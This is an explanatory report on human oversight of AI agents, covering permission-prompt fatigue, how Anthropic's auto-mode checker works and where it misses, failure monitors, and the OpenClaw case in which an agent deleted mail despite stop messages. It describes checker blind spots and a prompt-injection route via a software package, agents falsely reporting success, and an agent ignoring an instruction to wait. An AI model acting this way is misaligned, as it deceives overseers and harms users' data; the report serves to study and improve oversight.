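A rule that allows Python offers little more protection than one that allows everything, because a Python program can delete a folder or upload a file as easily as a shell command can. If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed most of the protection. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

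Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of the prompts they still saw. By August the figure was 97%, almost the same as Kiro's. As with Kiro, the approval rate cannot show how many requests should have been refused. To find out, Anthropic had to show people a command it knew was dangerous.

### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

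Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated checker that can replace permission prompts, and it blocked 937 (89%).

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. This looks like the habituation that researchers found with browser warnings. Differences between testers could also explain part of the drop, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

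Fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. If everyone had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The phone users in the experiment by Vance and colleagues did far better at first, but they had a list of permissions to refuse. Anthropic's testers had no such list and may never have thought of the prompts as something they were supposed to judge.

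Developers describe themselves more favorably. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permission requests in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters claimed to look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and that kind of attention should have caught Anthropic's planted command.

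Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. They had some reason to, because code can be reviewed later, but a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved without close review more often than those who did not. Perhaps heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but knowing about the danger was evidently not enough to make people read the prompts closely.

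### What the human reviewer adds

A maker could keep the prompts and add the checker, so that a command runs only if both let it through. Anthropic reports that 800 commands got past the tester but not the checker, and that six got past the checker but not the tester. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
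| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together they would have stopped

$$\frac{137 + 800 + 6}{1{,}053} = \frac{943}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%$$

The checker alone stopped 89.0%. The human reviewers added about 0.6 percentage points, and to do so they also answered all the other prompts in every session. If each session had 30 prompts, they would have given more than 31,000 answers for six extra catches.

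The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. These commands seem to have been harder for people to catch as well, which would make human review less useful as a backup for the software.

Adding the checker to the human reviewers would have raised the total from 13.6% to 89.6%. On these numbers, the routine prompt provides little protection compared with the checker.

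However, the experiment has no figure for harmless commands, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Other data suggest that the checker did not get its higher score that way. In Anthropic's March tests it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, while users in the field refuse 3% of the prompts they see. These figures come from different people and different work, so they can't properly measure sensitivity.

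### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be right, since users see a plan once, in plain language, when they are thinking about the task, whereas they are asked to approve a command in the middle of something else.

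But the two kinds of "no" mean different things. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user who doesn't accept a plan picks "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. Someone who wants to adjust only one step out of ten will choose that answer. If Anthropic counts each version of a plan separately, a user who asks for one revision and accepts the next has rejected half of the plans they saw, although nothing was wrong with the supervision or the agent.

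Plans also probably need changes more often than commands do. A plan contains many decisions, some of them matters of taste, while most commands carry out work the user has already agreed to. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands needed a correction, perfectly attentive users would produce the rates Anthropic observed. People who ask for a plan have also chosen to spend time on one.

The planted command is better evidence than the gap because it shows that people approve most dangerous commands, so at least some of the 97% is due to inattention. Nobody has planted equally serious errors in a plan and a command and compared how often people catch each. People may often miss errors in plans too. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people who could edit the flawed currency plan failed to fix it.

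One clear advantage of the plan dialog is that the user can explain a refusal. After a bare "no" to a command, the agent has to guess whether the user objects to that command or to the whole idea. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people say which they mean. Otherwise, an agent denied permission to upload a file to one website could reasonably try another.

### How the checker decides

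Auto mode became available in March 2026, and Anthropic made it the default on its individual and Team plans that August. It puts each action through a series of steps:

1. The user's own rules apply first. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules, such as one covering all Python programs, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. Most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder go ahead without a check.
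3. Everything else goes to the checker, a language model with a list of things to block. The list includes mass deletion, sending private data outside, and switching off safeguards.
4. A fast first stage answers only "block" or "allow", and leans towards blocking. If it says "block", a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

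The checker receives the user's messages, most of the agent's actions and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to steer the checker to a bad decision, and it removed the file and web content because an attacker may have planted instructions there. In tests, the checker was also worse at catching overreach when it received both. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps sounded reasonable. A checker that never reads the agent's explanations therefore has an advantage over a person reading a step log.

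With this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

Anthropic's March tests show what the second stage does:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees that the checker blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions that it missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
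| Artificial attempts to leak data that it missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless stops but also lets through a larger number of dangerous actions. In signal detection terms, much of this is a change of criterion, which Anthropic chose to keep the agent usable. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

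Even a false-stop rate of 0.4% produces more false alarms than catches when dangerous actions are rare. If ten of 10,000 actions were overreaching, the checker would block about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. A person who had to deal with that many false alarms would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Here, the agent usually responds to a false alarm by trying another way, and the user may never hear of it.

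### What the checker misses

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it can mistake a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code) for permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

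Vague requests are therefore the natural way to test auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the scope or the risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the checker because they were edits to project files. Anthropic lets those edits through, reasoning that developers can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of the files. But Ji and colleagues found that when the expected command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did examine, the checker still missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

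Ji and colleagues, who tested the April 2026 version, do not think their result contradicts the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, while Anthropic's cases came from employees' real sessions. That seems fair. Together, the two results show that a checker's error rate depends on the cases it is given. The 89% from Anthropic's experiment applies to "clearly dangerous" commands, which are the easiest kind for software with a list of dangerous things to recognize.

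Anthropic's August post, which doesn't discuss this stress test, reports changes to the checker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real programming sessions. Anthropic then gave the checker more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

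Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that a checker is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the checker than it seems, because only 0.09% succeeded on average when Anthropic's latest models ran without one. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and describes an attack that he doubts any checker could stop. In this attack, the agent follows instructions in a software package to run an ordinary-looking download before its tests, and the download steals the data. He would rather limit what the agent can reach.

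### How far the comparison holds

Anthropic studied its own product and had commercial reasons to want fewer prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the company's site, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode. Anthropic does not list the dangerous commands it used to test the checker. If they resembled the entries on the checker's block list, the test favoured the checker.

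The testers also had little reason to care, because they were working in someone else's test environment and had nothing to lose. Some may have approved a command because they assumed, correctly, that it couldn't hurt anyone. Akhawe and Felt saw a similar gap between the laboratory and real browsing, where people heeded far more warnings. A developer looking at a command that would erase their own work might well do better than 13.6%.

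An independent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), found a much higher refusal rate. Its 34 participants answered a prompt for each of 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had authorised. They approved 40% of the overreaching actions and refused the other 60%. The participants saw few prompts, and many were for overreaching actions, so they had neither time to tire nor much reason to trust the agent. Developers at work probably refuse less than 60% of such actions, but the gap between 60% and 13.6% shows how much the refusal rate depends on the setting.

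The same experiment shows that a checker's usefulness depends on how it involves the user. A second group of 44 people had an automated reviewer. Judging by the numbers, it flagged all seven overreaching actions for every participant, but it left the decision to them, and they approved 46% of the flagged actions. The result was no better than asking people about every action. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and did worst, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who answered every prompt. Auto mode avoids the second group's problem by blocking the action and turning to the user only after repeated blocks.

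Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Those are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly more dangerous overall despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out.

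Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when the stakes are high. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each step himself when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. There are more opportunities for serious harm in sessions like his, regardless of who or what approves the actions.

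None of these objections justifies the routine prompt. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch about 41%, less than half the checker's rate. The objections do limit the claim to routine prompts and typical users. Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

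Two of the customers Vorwerck interviewed want to approve what the agent sends to other people. One goes back to approving each item before the agent posts a code review in his name, and the other set auto mode not to approve messages and emails. The Apple employees in the study by Cheng and colleagues wanted something similar. This approach gives the user a few decisions that only they can make.

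### From code to most Claude apps

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. An automated check now replaces the user's approval by default in products that people use for far more than programming. The current version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists auto mode as the starting mode for Claude Code on every plan, in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

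Anthropic says the data in its August post apply only to Claude Code, so the experiment doesn't show how well the check works in the other apps. Some of the conditions that make it work for code are missing elsewhere. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can take back an email once it has been sent. A checker can also read what a shell command will do, whereas an agent in a browser may act by clicking a point on the screen. If the checker saw the user's request and the click, but not the page, it couldn't detect that the click selected a Sunday. Even a checker that saw the page could approve the Sunday tickets if it looked only for destructive or unauthorised actions.

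People outside programming are more likely to state a limit in conversation than to write a rule. In Claude Code, the checker treats a sentence such as "don't push" as a reason to block that action until the user lifts the limit. But the checker rereads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

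A user can also write a rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode. For a shopping agent, the obvious place for one is the payment. If that were the only prompt in a week, the user would have little chance to get used to it, but they might not read it anyway. The early testers had seen few prompts and still approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

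## When users step in, and whether an agent can predict it

An agent that must ask before every payment gives the user the same prompt whether or not anything is wrong. An agent that could predict when its user would want to step in could ask only at those moments. To build one, researchers first need a record of when people step in without being asked.

### Four hundred web sessions

CowCorpus, a dataset released in 2026, is a record of this kind. Twenty people aged 20 to 30, most of whom used AI several times a day, each did 20 tasks on real websites with a browser extension called CowPilot. Ten tasks were standard, and participants chose the other ten, such as comparing prices or booking a flight. The 400 sessions contain more than 4,200 actions, some by the person and some by the agent.

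CowPilot, which used GPT-4o, highlighted each action on the page before carrying it out. The user could let it go ahead, pause it, or take over at any point. On the standard tasks the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the user for 24, not counting the time users spent watching.

The researchers described each user by four measures:

- how often they stepped in
- how much of the work they then did themselves
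- how late in the task they stepped in
- whether they handed control back

Suppose the museum booking takes 20 steps. At step 12, one user corrects the date and lets the agent finish, while another takes over and does the rest by hand. Both stepped in once, at the same point, but they differ in how much they did and whether they handed control back to the agent.

These measures separated the users into four styles. Hands-off users never stepped in. Hands-on users supervised the agent closely, collaborative users shared the task with it, and takeover users ended up doing the job themselves.

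The dataset may leave out some of the worst sessions, such as runs that people gave up on in frustration, because they could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit.

### Why people stepped in

CowCorpus users stepped in both to correct the agent and to express preferences. For example, a user who changes Sunday to Saturday is correcting a mistake, while one who notices a guided tour on the page and picks that instead is changing the request, although the agent did as it was told. A log shows both as interventions, so not every logged intervention means the agent made an error.

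Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Here, Let Me Help*, studied 30 people who did 12 shopping, travel and information-seeking tasks with a web agent on live sites. When and how people stepped in depended on the task's structure and where the agent broke down. The study separates explicit interventions, in which the user halts or overrides the agent, from implicit ones, in which the user guides it or prepares the page without stopping it. An implicit intervention might be opening the calendar to the right month before the agent gets there.

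A maker who counts only pauses and takeovers will miss this kind of help, which is also hard to measure. *Here, Let Me Help*, CHI 2026 map's review of the study, notes that the researchers relied on mouse movements and screen recordings, which only roughly show what someone intended. Most participants were new to web agents, and experienced users may step in earlier or put up with less.

### Predicting the next intervention

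The CowCorpus researchers trained two open models, Gemma 27B and LLaVA 8B, to predict at each step whether the user would step in. Each model receives the history of what the user and the agent have done, a screenshot, and a text outline of the page. The researchers trained the models on 1,247 steps and tested them on 251 steps from other sessions. Users had stepped in at 37 of those 251.

The main result is that training raised the models' accuracy in predicting interventions by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Gemma's accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3%. But a model that never predicts an intervention also scores 85.3%, because users let most steps pass. The untrained Gemma scored poorly because it predicted an intervention at almost every step.

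The published rates give a clearer picture when converted into counts. The table also includes sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from those counts.

| Model | Interventions predicted | False alarms | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts one | 0 of 37 | 0 of 214 | 85.3% | – |
| Gemma 27B, untrained | 34 of 37 | 188 of 214 | 23.9% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 8 of 37 | 36 of 214 | 74.1% | 0.18 |
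| Claude 4 Sonnet, untrained | 12 of 37 | 55 of 214 | 68.1% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 16 of 37 | 59 of 214 | 68.1% | 0.43 |
| Gemma 27B, trained | 8 of 37 | 8 of 214 | 85.3% | 1.00 |

Training helped. The trained model was much better at distinguishing the steps where people intervened from the others. Half of the interventions it predicted actually happened, compared with about one in five for the commercial models. But it still missed 29 of the 37 interventions. With so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 11% to 37%.

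The researchers also adapted LLaVA to each style of user. Each version generally did best on its own group, which suggests that learning an individual's habits is worthwhile. The exception was the version for the takeover group, which had only 11 interventions to learn from.

### A score for good timing

Since accuracy rewards silence, the researchers devised a timing score. It gives credit for predicting the exact step and takes credit away for false alarms before it:

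$$\text{score} = \frac{\sigma\left(h - 0.2\sum_i d_i^2\right)}{\sigma(1)}, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the model predicts the exact step and 0 if it doesn't, and $d_i$ is how many steps early each false alarm came. A perfect prediction scores 1. If the user steps in at step 12 and the model predicts both step 10 and step 12, the sum inside the brackets is $1 - 0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.2$, and the score is

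$$\frac{\sigma(0.2)}{\sigma(1)} \approx \frac{0.550}{0.731} \approx 0.75$$

The formula gives too high a score to a model that never prompts the user. Such a model has no hits and no false alarms, so it scores $\sigma(0)/\sigma(1) \approx 0.68$, more than twice the best result that the researchers report for any model. A model that raises a single alarm one step early, and none at the exact step, scores 0.62. It is therefore penalized for prompting slightly early instead of staying silent, although a user might be glad of the extra few seconds.

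The paper's own results do not follow the formula as printed. Its appendix gives a score of 0 to the model that never asks and 0.151 to the one that asks at every step, so the researchers must have applied some further rule. Giving zero only where the model raised no alarm at all could produce the trained Gemma's reported score of 0.303. Giving zero for every missed intervention could not, at least if the published figure is an average over interventions, because Gemma predicted 8 of 37, which would limit its average to 0.22.

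Changing the 0.2 penalty hardly affected how the models ranked, so the score is stable. But models with similar scores can differ in ways a user would notice. Untrained Claude scored 0.293, almost the same as trained Gemma, but raised 55 false alarms to Gemma's eight. Before adopting a score like this, a maker should check how it rates an agent that stays silent and one that asks constantly.

### Four people try it

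The researchers then built the predictor into CowPilot to create PlowPilot, which asks the user only when it predicts they will step in. The researchers invited all 20 participants back, and four came. In the latest version of the paper, their usefulness ratings are 36.8% higher for PlowPilot than for CowPilot. An earlier version reported a 26.5% increase.

CowPilot's users gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 7 when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, and PlowPilot's gave 5.25. The 4.05 average probably covers all 20 original participants, because four whole-number ratings cannot average 4.05. People who volunteer for a second round may like the tool more than those who don't, and they had already practised on 20 tasks. Nobody went back to the old version for comparison.

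The four felt that PlowPilot avoided needless interruptions, which is encouraging, but their ratings do not show whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes.

### When people did step in, and when they should have

A more serious problem is that the training data record when people did step in, which may not be when they should have. If users overlook the word "Sunday", the data mark that step as needing no intervention, and the model learns not to ask there. Even a model that predicted interventions perfectly would ask only about the errors that people catch anyway.

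Such a predictor could still be useful. CowCorpus users were watching the agent, and a predictor might help a distracted user catch as many errors as they did. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which watchful users catch 50 and distracted users 10. A perfect predictor of interventions would alert the distracted user to all 50. One that predicts 22% of interventions, as the trained Gemma did, would alert them to about 11.

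The researchers left hands-off users out of both training and testing because these users never stepped in, which left the model nothing to predict. This makes sense for the experiment, but hands-off users most need a prompt. They may not have stepped in because the agent did well, or they may have let its mistakes through. Including them would also make interventions rarer, so a larger share of the model's alarms would be false.

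People also step in when they don't need to. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), people and language models watched a student work on brain teasers and could interrupt to help. On questions the student would have solved unaided, people interrupted 37% of the time, and 40% of the time when they had full information. With the same information, the models' rate fell from 72% to zero. A model that copies human timing will therefore copy some needless interruptions as well as failures to step in when needed.

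### Detecting a run that is going wrong

The agent's own behaviour could also trigger a takeover request. Most simply, the agent could report when it is in trouble, but Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found in *CURA* that a capable agent almost never did. The agent, which used the model Qwen3.7-Plus, fully solved 290 of 361 desktop tasks. In 64 (90%) of the 71 failed runs, it announced success at the end. It had a command for declaring failure but never used it. In one failed run it wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later reported that the task was done.

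The agent's instructions partly explain this. They reserved the failure command for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check that the task was possible. Seven impossible tasks passed that check, and in four of them the agent recognised in its reasoning that the task couldn't be done, then deferred to the check. A weaker agent on the same tasks declared failure 142 times, though more than half of its claims of success were false. The 90% figure therefore describes only one system, but it's a good reason not to depend on an agent's own report.

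CURA is a separate monitor that reads the record of the run as it happens. At each step it combines six signals into a suspicion score, $S_t$. The score rises when the agent writes phrases such as "not working" or "try again", produces a lot of text, behaves unlike it does in successful runs, or stops reaching new screens. The monitor keeps a running total:

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + S_t - 0.5)$$

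It raises an alarm when the total $W_t$ reaches a threshold. The effect of one odd step soon fades, because each ordinary step with a score of zero subtracts 0.5 from the total. If every step scores 1.5, the total grows by one each time and crosses a threshold of 16.97 at step 17.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, to be 95% confident that false alarms would stay below a chosen limit.

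| Limit on false alarms | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Median warning before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 71 | 7 of 290 | 42 steps |
| 10% | 30 of 71 | 19 of 290 | 31 steps |
| 20% | 43 of 71 | 46 of 290 | 19 steps |

At the middle setting, CURA flagged 42% of the failures. If the agent takes three seconds per step, a warning 31 steps before the end of the task comes about a minute and a half ahead, well over the 20 seconds assumed earlier for a user to return and read the log. But the time budget may run out long before the task ends. If an agent sends the wrong email at step 10 and then struggles until step 60, the alarm could come well before the end of the task but too late to stop the email.

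Much of CURA's success comes from detecting that a run has gone on too long. A simple alarm at step 40, which any maker could easily add today, caught 24 of the 71 failures with about the same rate of false alarms as CURA.

CURA is weak on short failures. Half of the failed runs lasted about 23 steps or fewer, which is less than the median warning, so the long warnings must have come from unusually long runs. CURA caught 17 of 28 failures in tasks that used several applications, but only two of nine in the browser, where consumer agents do much of their work. In one document-editing task, the agent faithfully carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions, and nothing in its behaviour showed the mistake. The Sunday booking would look much the same, with a few tidy steps followed by a confident report.

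The monitor also can't identify what has gone wrong, so a takeover request based on it could state only that the agent seems to be struggling. The user would have to find the reason in the step log.

The experiment did not test whether a person could then rescue the run, because the overseer was a stronger AI model. When the researchers reran 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm triggered the overseer on 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. Some would probably have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. There is some reason to think people can help a stuck agent. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) found that making websites harder to use lowered the success rates of six agents by 18 to 28 percentage points, three to five times the drop for people.

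A model that predicts when users will step in would miss errors that people tend not to notice, and a detector of abnormal agent behavior would miss errors that occur while the agent behaves normally. Plausible, silent failures fit both descriptions, so both methods would miss this important group of errors. Either method could reduce the number of prompts elsewhere in a task, but neither can safely replace a fixed stop before an irreversible step.

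### Waiting for the agent to fix its own mistake

A correct alarm can still be unnecessary, because the agent may fix the error itself. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded agent runs and found that the agents later corrected 725 of them without help. Agents recovered from 55% of errors in one set of desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a separate set of web tasks. The typical recovery took two or three steps, so a user who returned seven steps after the alarm would often find the error already fixed.

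But waiting is not always safe. Some recoveries took dozens of steps, and an agent cannot undo a payment the way it can correct text typed in the wrong box. Fixing only some errors also helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they fixed every error, 18% of those in which they fixed some, and 21% of those in which they fixed none.

Duan and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the task and up to five recent steps, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the agent, the model identified 59% to 75% of the errors that lasted, and about 70% of its warnings were right. A maker could use its forecasts to hold back a prompt while the agent is doing something reversible. The researchers tested only the forecasts, so we don't know whether acting on them improves results.

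When the user does step in, the agent still has to adjust to the change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested web agents by interrupting them partway through a task to add to the request, revise it or withdraw part of it. The agents ran on six strong models, yet they often kept relying on assumptions from the old request. A user who answers a prompt, changes Sunday to Saturday and hands back control should therefore check the date again before paying.

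## The OpenClaw inbox deletion and the stop command that failed

Most people who let errors through in the experiments so far did not notice them or did not recognise them as errors. Summer Yue recognised the agent's error and tried to stop it while there was still mail to save, but the agent carried on. Her intervention failed at the last of the six conditions for an effective intervention, that the person's action takes effect.

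Yue was a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, and her post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026). OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps. Yue ran hers on a Mac mini. It was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to look at her personal inbox too, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

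Willison reproduces Yue's posts of 23 February 2026 and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6 pm, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. One of its commands was to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except messages on a list to keep. Over the next three minutes, she told it to stop three times from her phone, but it continued. She ran to the Mac mini and "killed all the processes on the host", as she later told the agent in a message quoted by IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

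Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the agent "irreversibly" deleted more than 200 emails. She may have permanently lost fewer, because the command in the screenshot refers to trash, and people can usually restore messages from a trash folder.

### How the instruction to wait was lost

Yue's explanation involves compaction, which is how an agent copes with a conversation that has grown too long. It works like this:

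1. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Yue's instructions and the emails the agent read all had to fit inside it.
2. For weeks, Yue had used the agent on a small "toy" inbox, which it handled well. Her real inbox was far larger and filled the window.
3. The software then replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a shorter version. This is compaction, and it loses detail.
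4. According to Yue, the shorter version left out her instruction to wait.
5. The agent still had the task of sorting the inbox and still had access to the mail, so it started deleting.

This is plausible, but it remains Yue's inference. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* summarises a TechCrunch report that presents compaction as what she believes happened. Yue mentioned another possible factor in replies quoted by Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand but thought she might have missed something. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* points out that there is no public session log or post-mortem from OpenClaw to settle the question. The agent wrote that it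 had broken her instruction, but a language model can produce such an admission without any record of what went wrong.

Whatever the cause, Yue's approval requirement existed only as a sentence in a chat. The agent later wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file that it must get approval first. This is safer because text in that file survives compaction, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it. If the mail tool had refused to delete anything without approval, forgetting the instruction would have done no harm.

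### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw did have a working stop command in February. If a user sent `/stop`, or a message consisting only of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt", the software ended the run without consulting the model. The code change OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows both this old list and a longer one that replaced it. Yue's messages were not on the old list:

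| Message | Old list | Version 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not do that" | No match | Stops the run |
| "Stop don't do anything" | No match | Stops the run |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | No match | Stops the run |
| "Stop" on its own | Stops the run | Stops the run |

If Yue was running a version with the old list, a single word from her phone would probably have ended the run, and her command failed because she added "OpenClaw" to it. It is hard to blame her for not knowing this, since someone watching their mail disappear will type whatever comes to mind.

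The agent may not have read her messages. In April 2026, the documentation for openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, still listed "collect" as the default setting. In this mode, the software holds new messages until the current run ends and then delivers them together. If Yue had the same default, the software was holding her orders to stop while the agent kept deleting. This is also an inference, because nobody has published her settings, but it would explain the agent's behaviour without assuming that the model read three orders and disregarded them.

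### Requested and enforced stops

These details show the difference between requesting a stop and enforcing one. A requested stop is text that the model reads and may not act on, while an enforced stop is a command that makes the software around the model cancel the run, whatever the model would have done next. Yue believed she was giving orders, but the software treated her messages as conversation. The two kinds of stop look the same in a chat app because the user types and sends both as messages.

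OpenClaw's documentation now distinguishes between asking the agent to stop and using a stop command. *Steering queue* explains that an ordinary message asking the agent to stop "does not confirm that the active turn stopped", whereas a stop command takes a separate path and reports the outcome. By default, ordinary messages now reach the model during a run instead of waiting for the end. This makes a requested stop faster, but the software normally lets the current command finish first. If that command is a loop that deletes 200 emails one by one, the model receives the request to stop only after all 200 are deleted.

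An enforced stop also has to meet several practical requirements, and OpenClaw's later changes show how many there are.

A stop control should work from every device on which the user can give the agent work. OpenClaw's browser interface already had a Stop button in February, but that was little help to someone using a chat app on a phone. Version 2026.2.24 recognizes a longer list of stop phrases, including some in other languages, and ignores trailing exclamation marks (OpenClaw (2026)). The new phrases closely follow Yue's wording and would have worked for her, but "stop deleting my emails" would still fail because the software matches only whole messages. If the agent halted at any message containing "stop", it would also halt at "add a stop in Lyon". A large button avoids the need to match phrases.

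The stop should also reach work that is waiting or running elsewhere. OpenClaw's `/stop` ends the current run, clears queued follow-ups and stops any sub-agents that the run started. When the user stops a whole session, it cancels the queue before the active run so that a waiting task cannot start in a half-stopped session (OpenClaw's *Command queue*). Background commands are a gap, because OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to kill them, which is again a requested stop. In June, the Openclaw Newsletter (2026) listed a fix for another gap, in which `/stop` did nothing while a manual compaction command was running.

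The user then needs confirmation that the agent has stopped. A tick beside a sent message shows only that the message arrived. The Interflug crew wrongly believed they had disconnected the autopilot, and a user who types "stop" and puts the phone away could be just as wrong about the agent. OpenClaw's reply to `/stop` includes the number of sub-agents it stopped, which is more useful than just "OK", but a separate list of anything still running would be better still.

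Finally, the user needs a record of what the agent did before it stopped. OpenClaw keeps a transcript and labels any command it skipped because of a new message. For an inbox, the most useful record would be a list of the messages moved, with a button to put them back.

### When there is no time to stop

Wang and colleagues examined 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, a term they use broadly enough to include chatbots, and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They also recorded whether the agent was working with high autonomy, meaning that it took the lead and made decisions between the points where a person was involved. Four of the categories matter most here, and an incident can belong to more than one:

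| Failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it has further effects | 152 | 38 |
| Someone sees the problem too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop or take over fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can properly undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |

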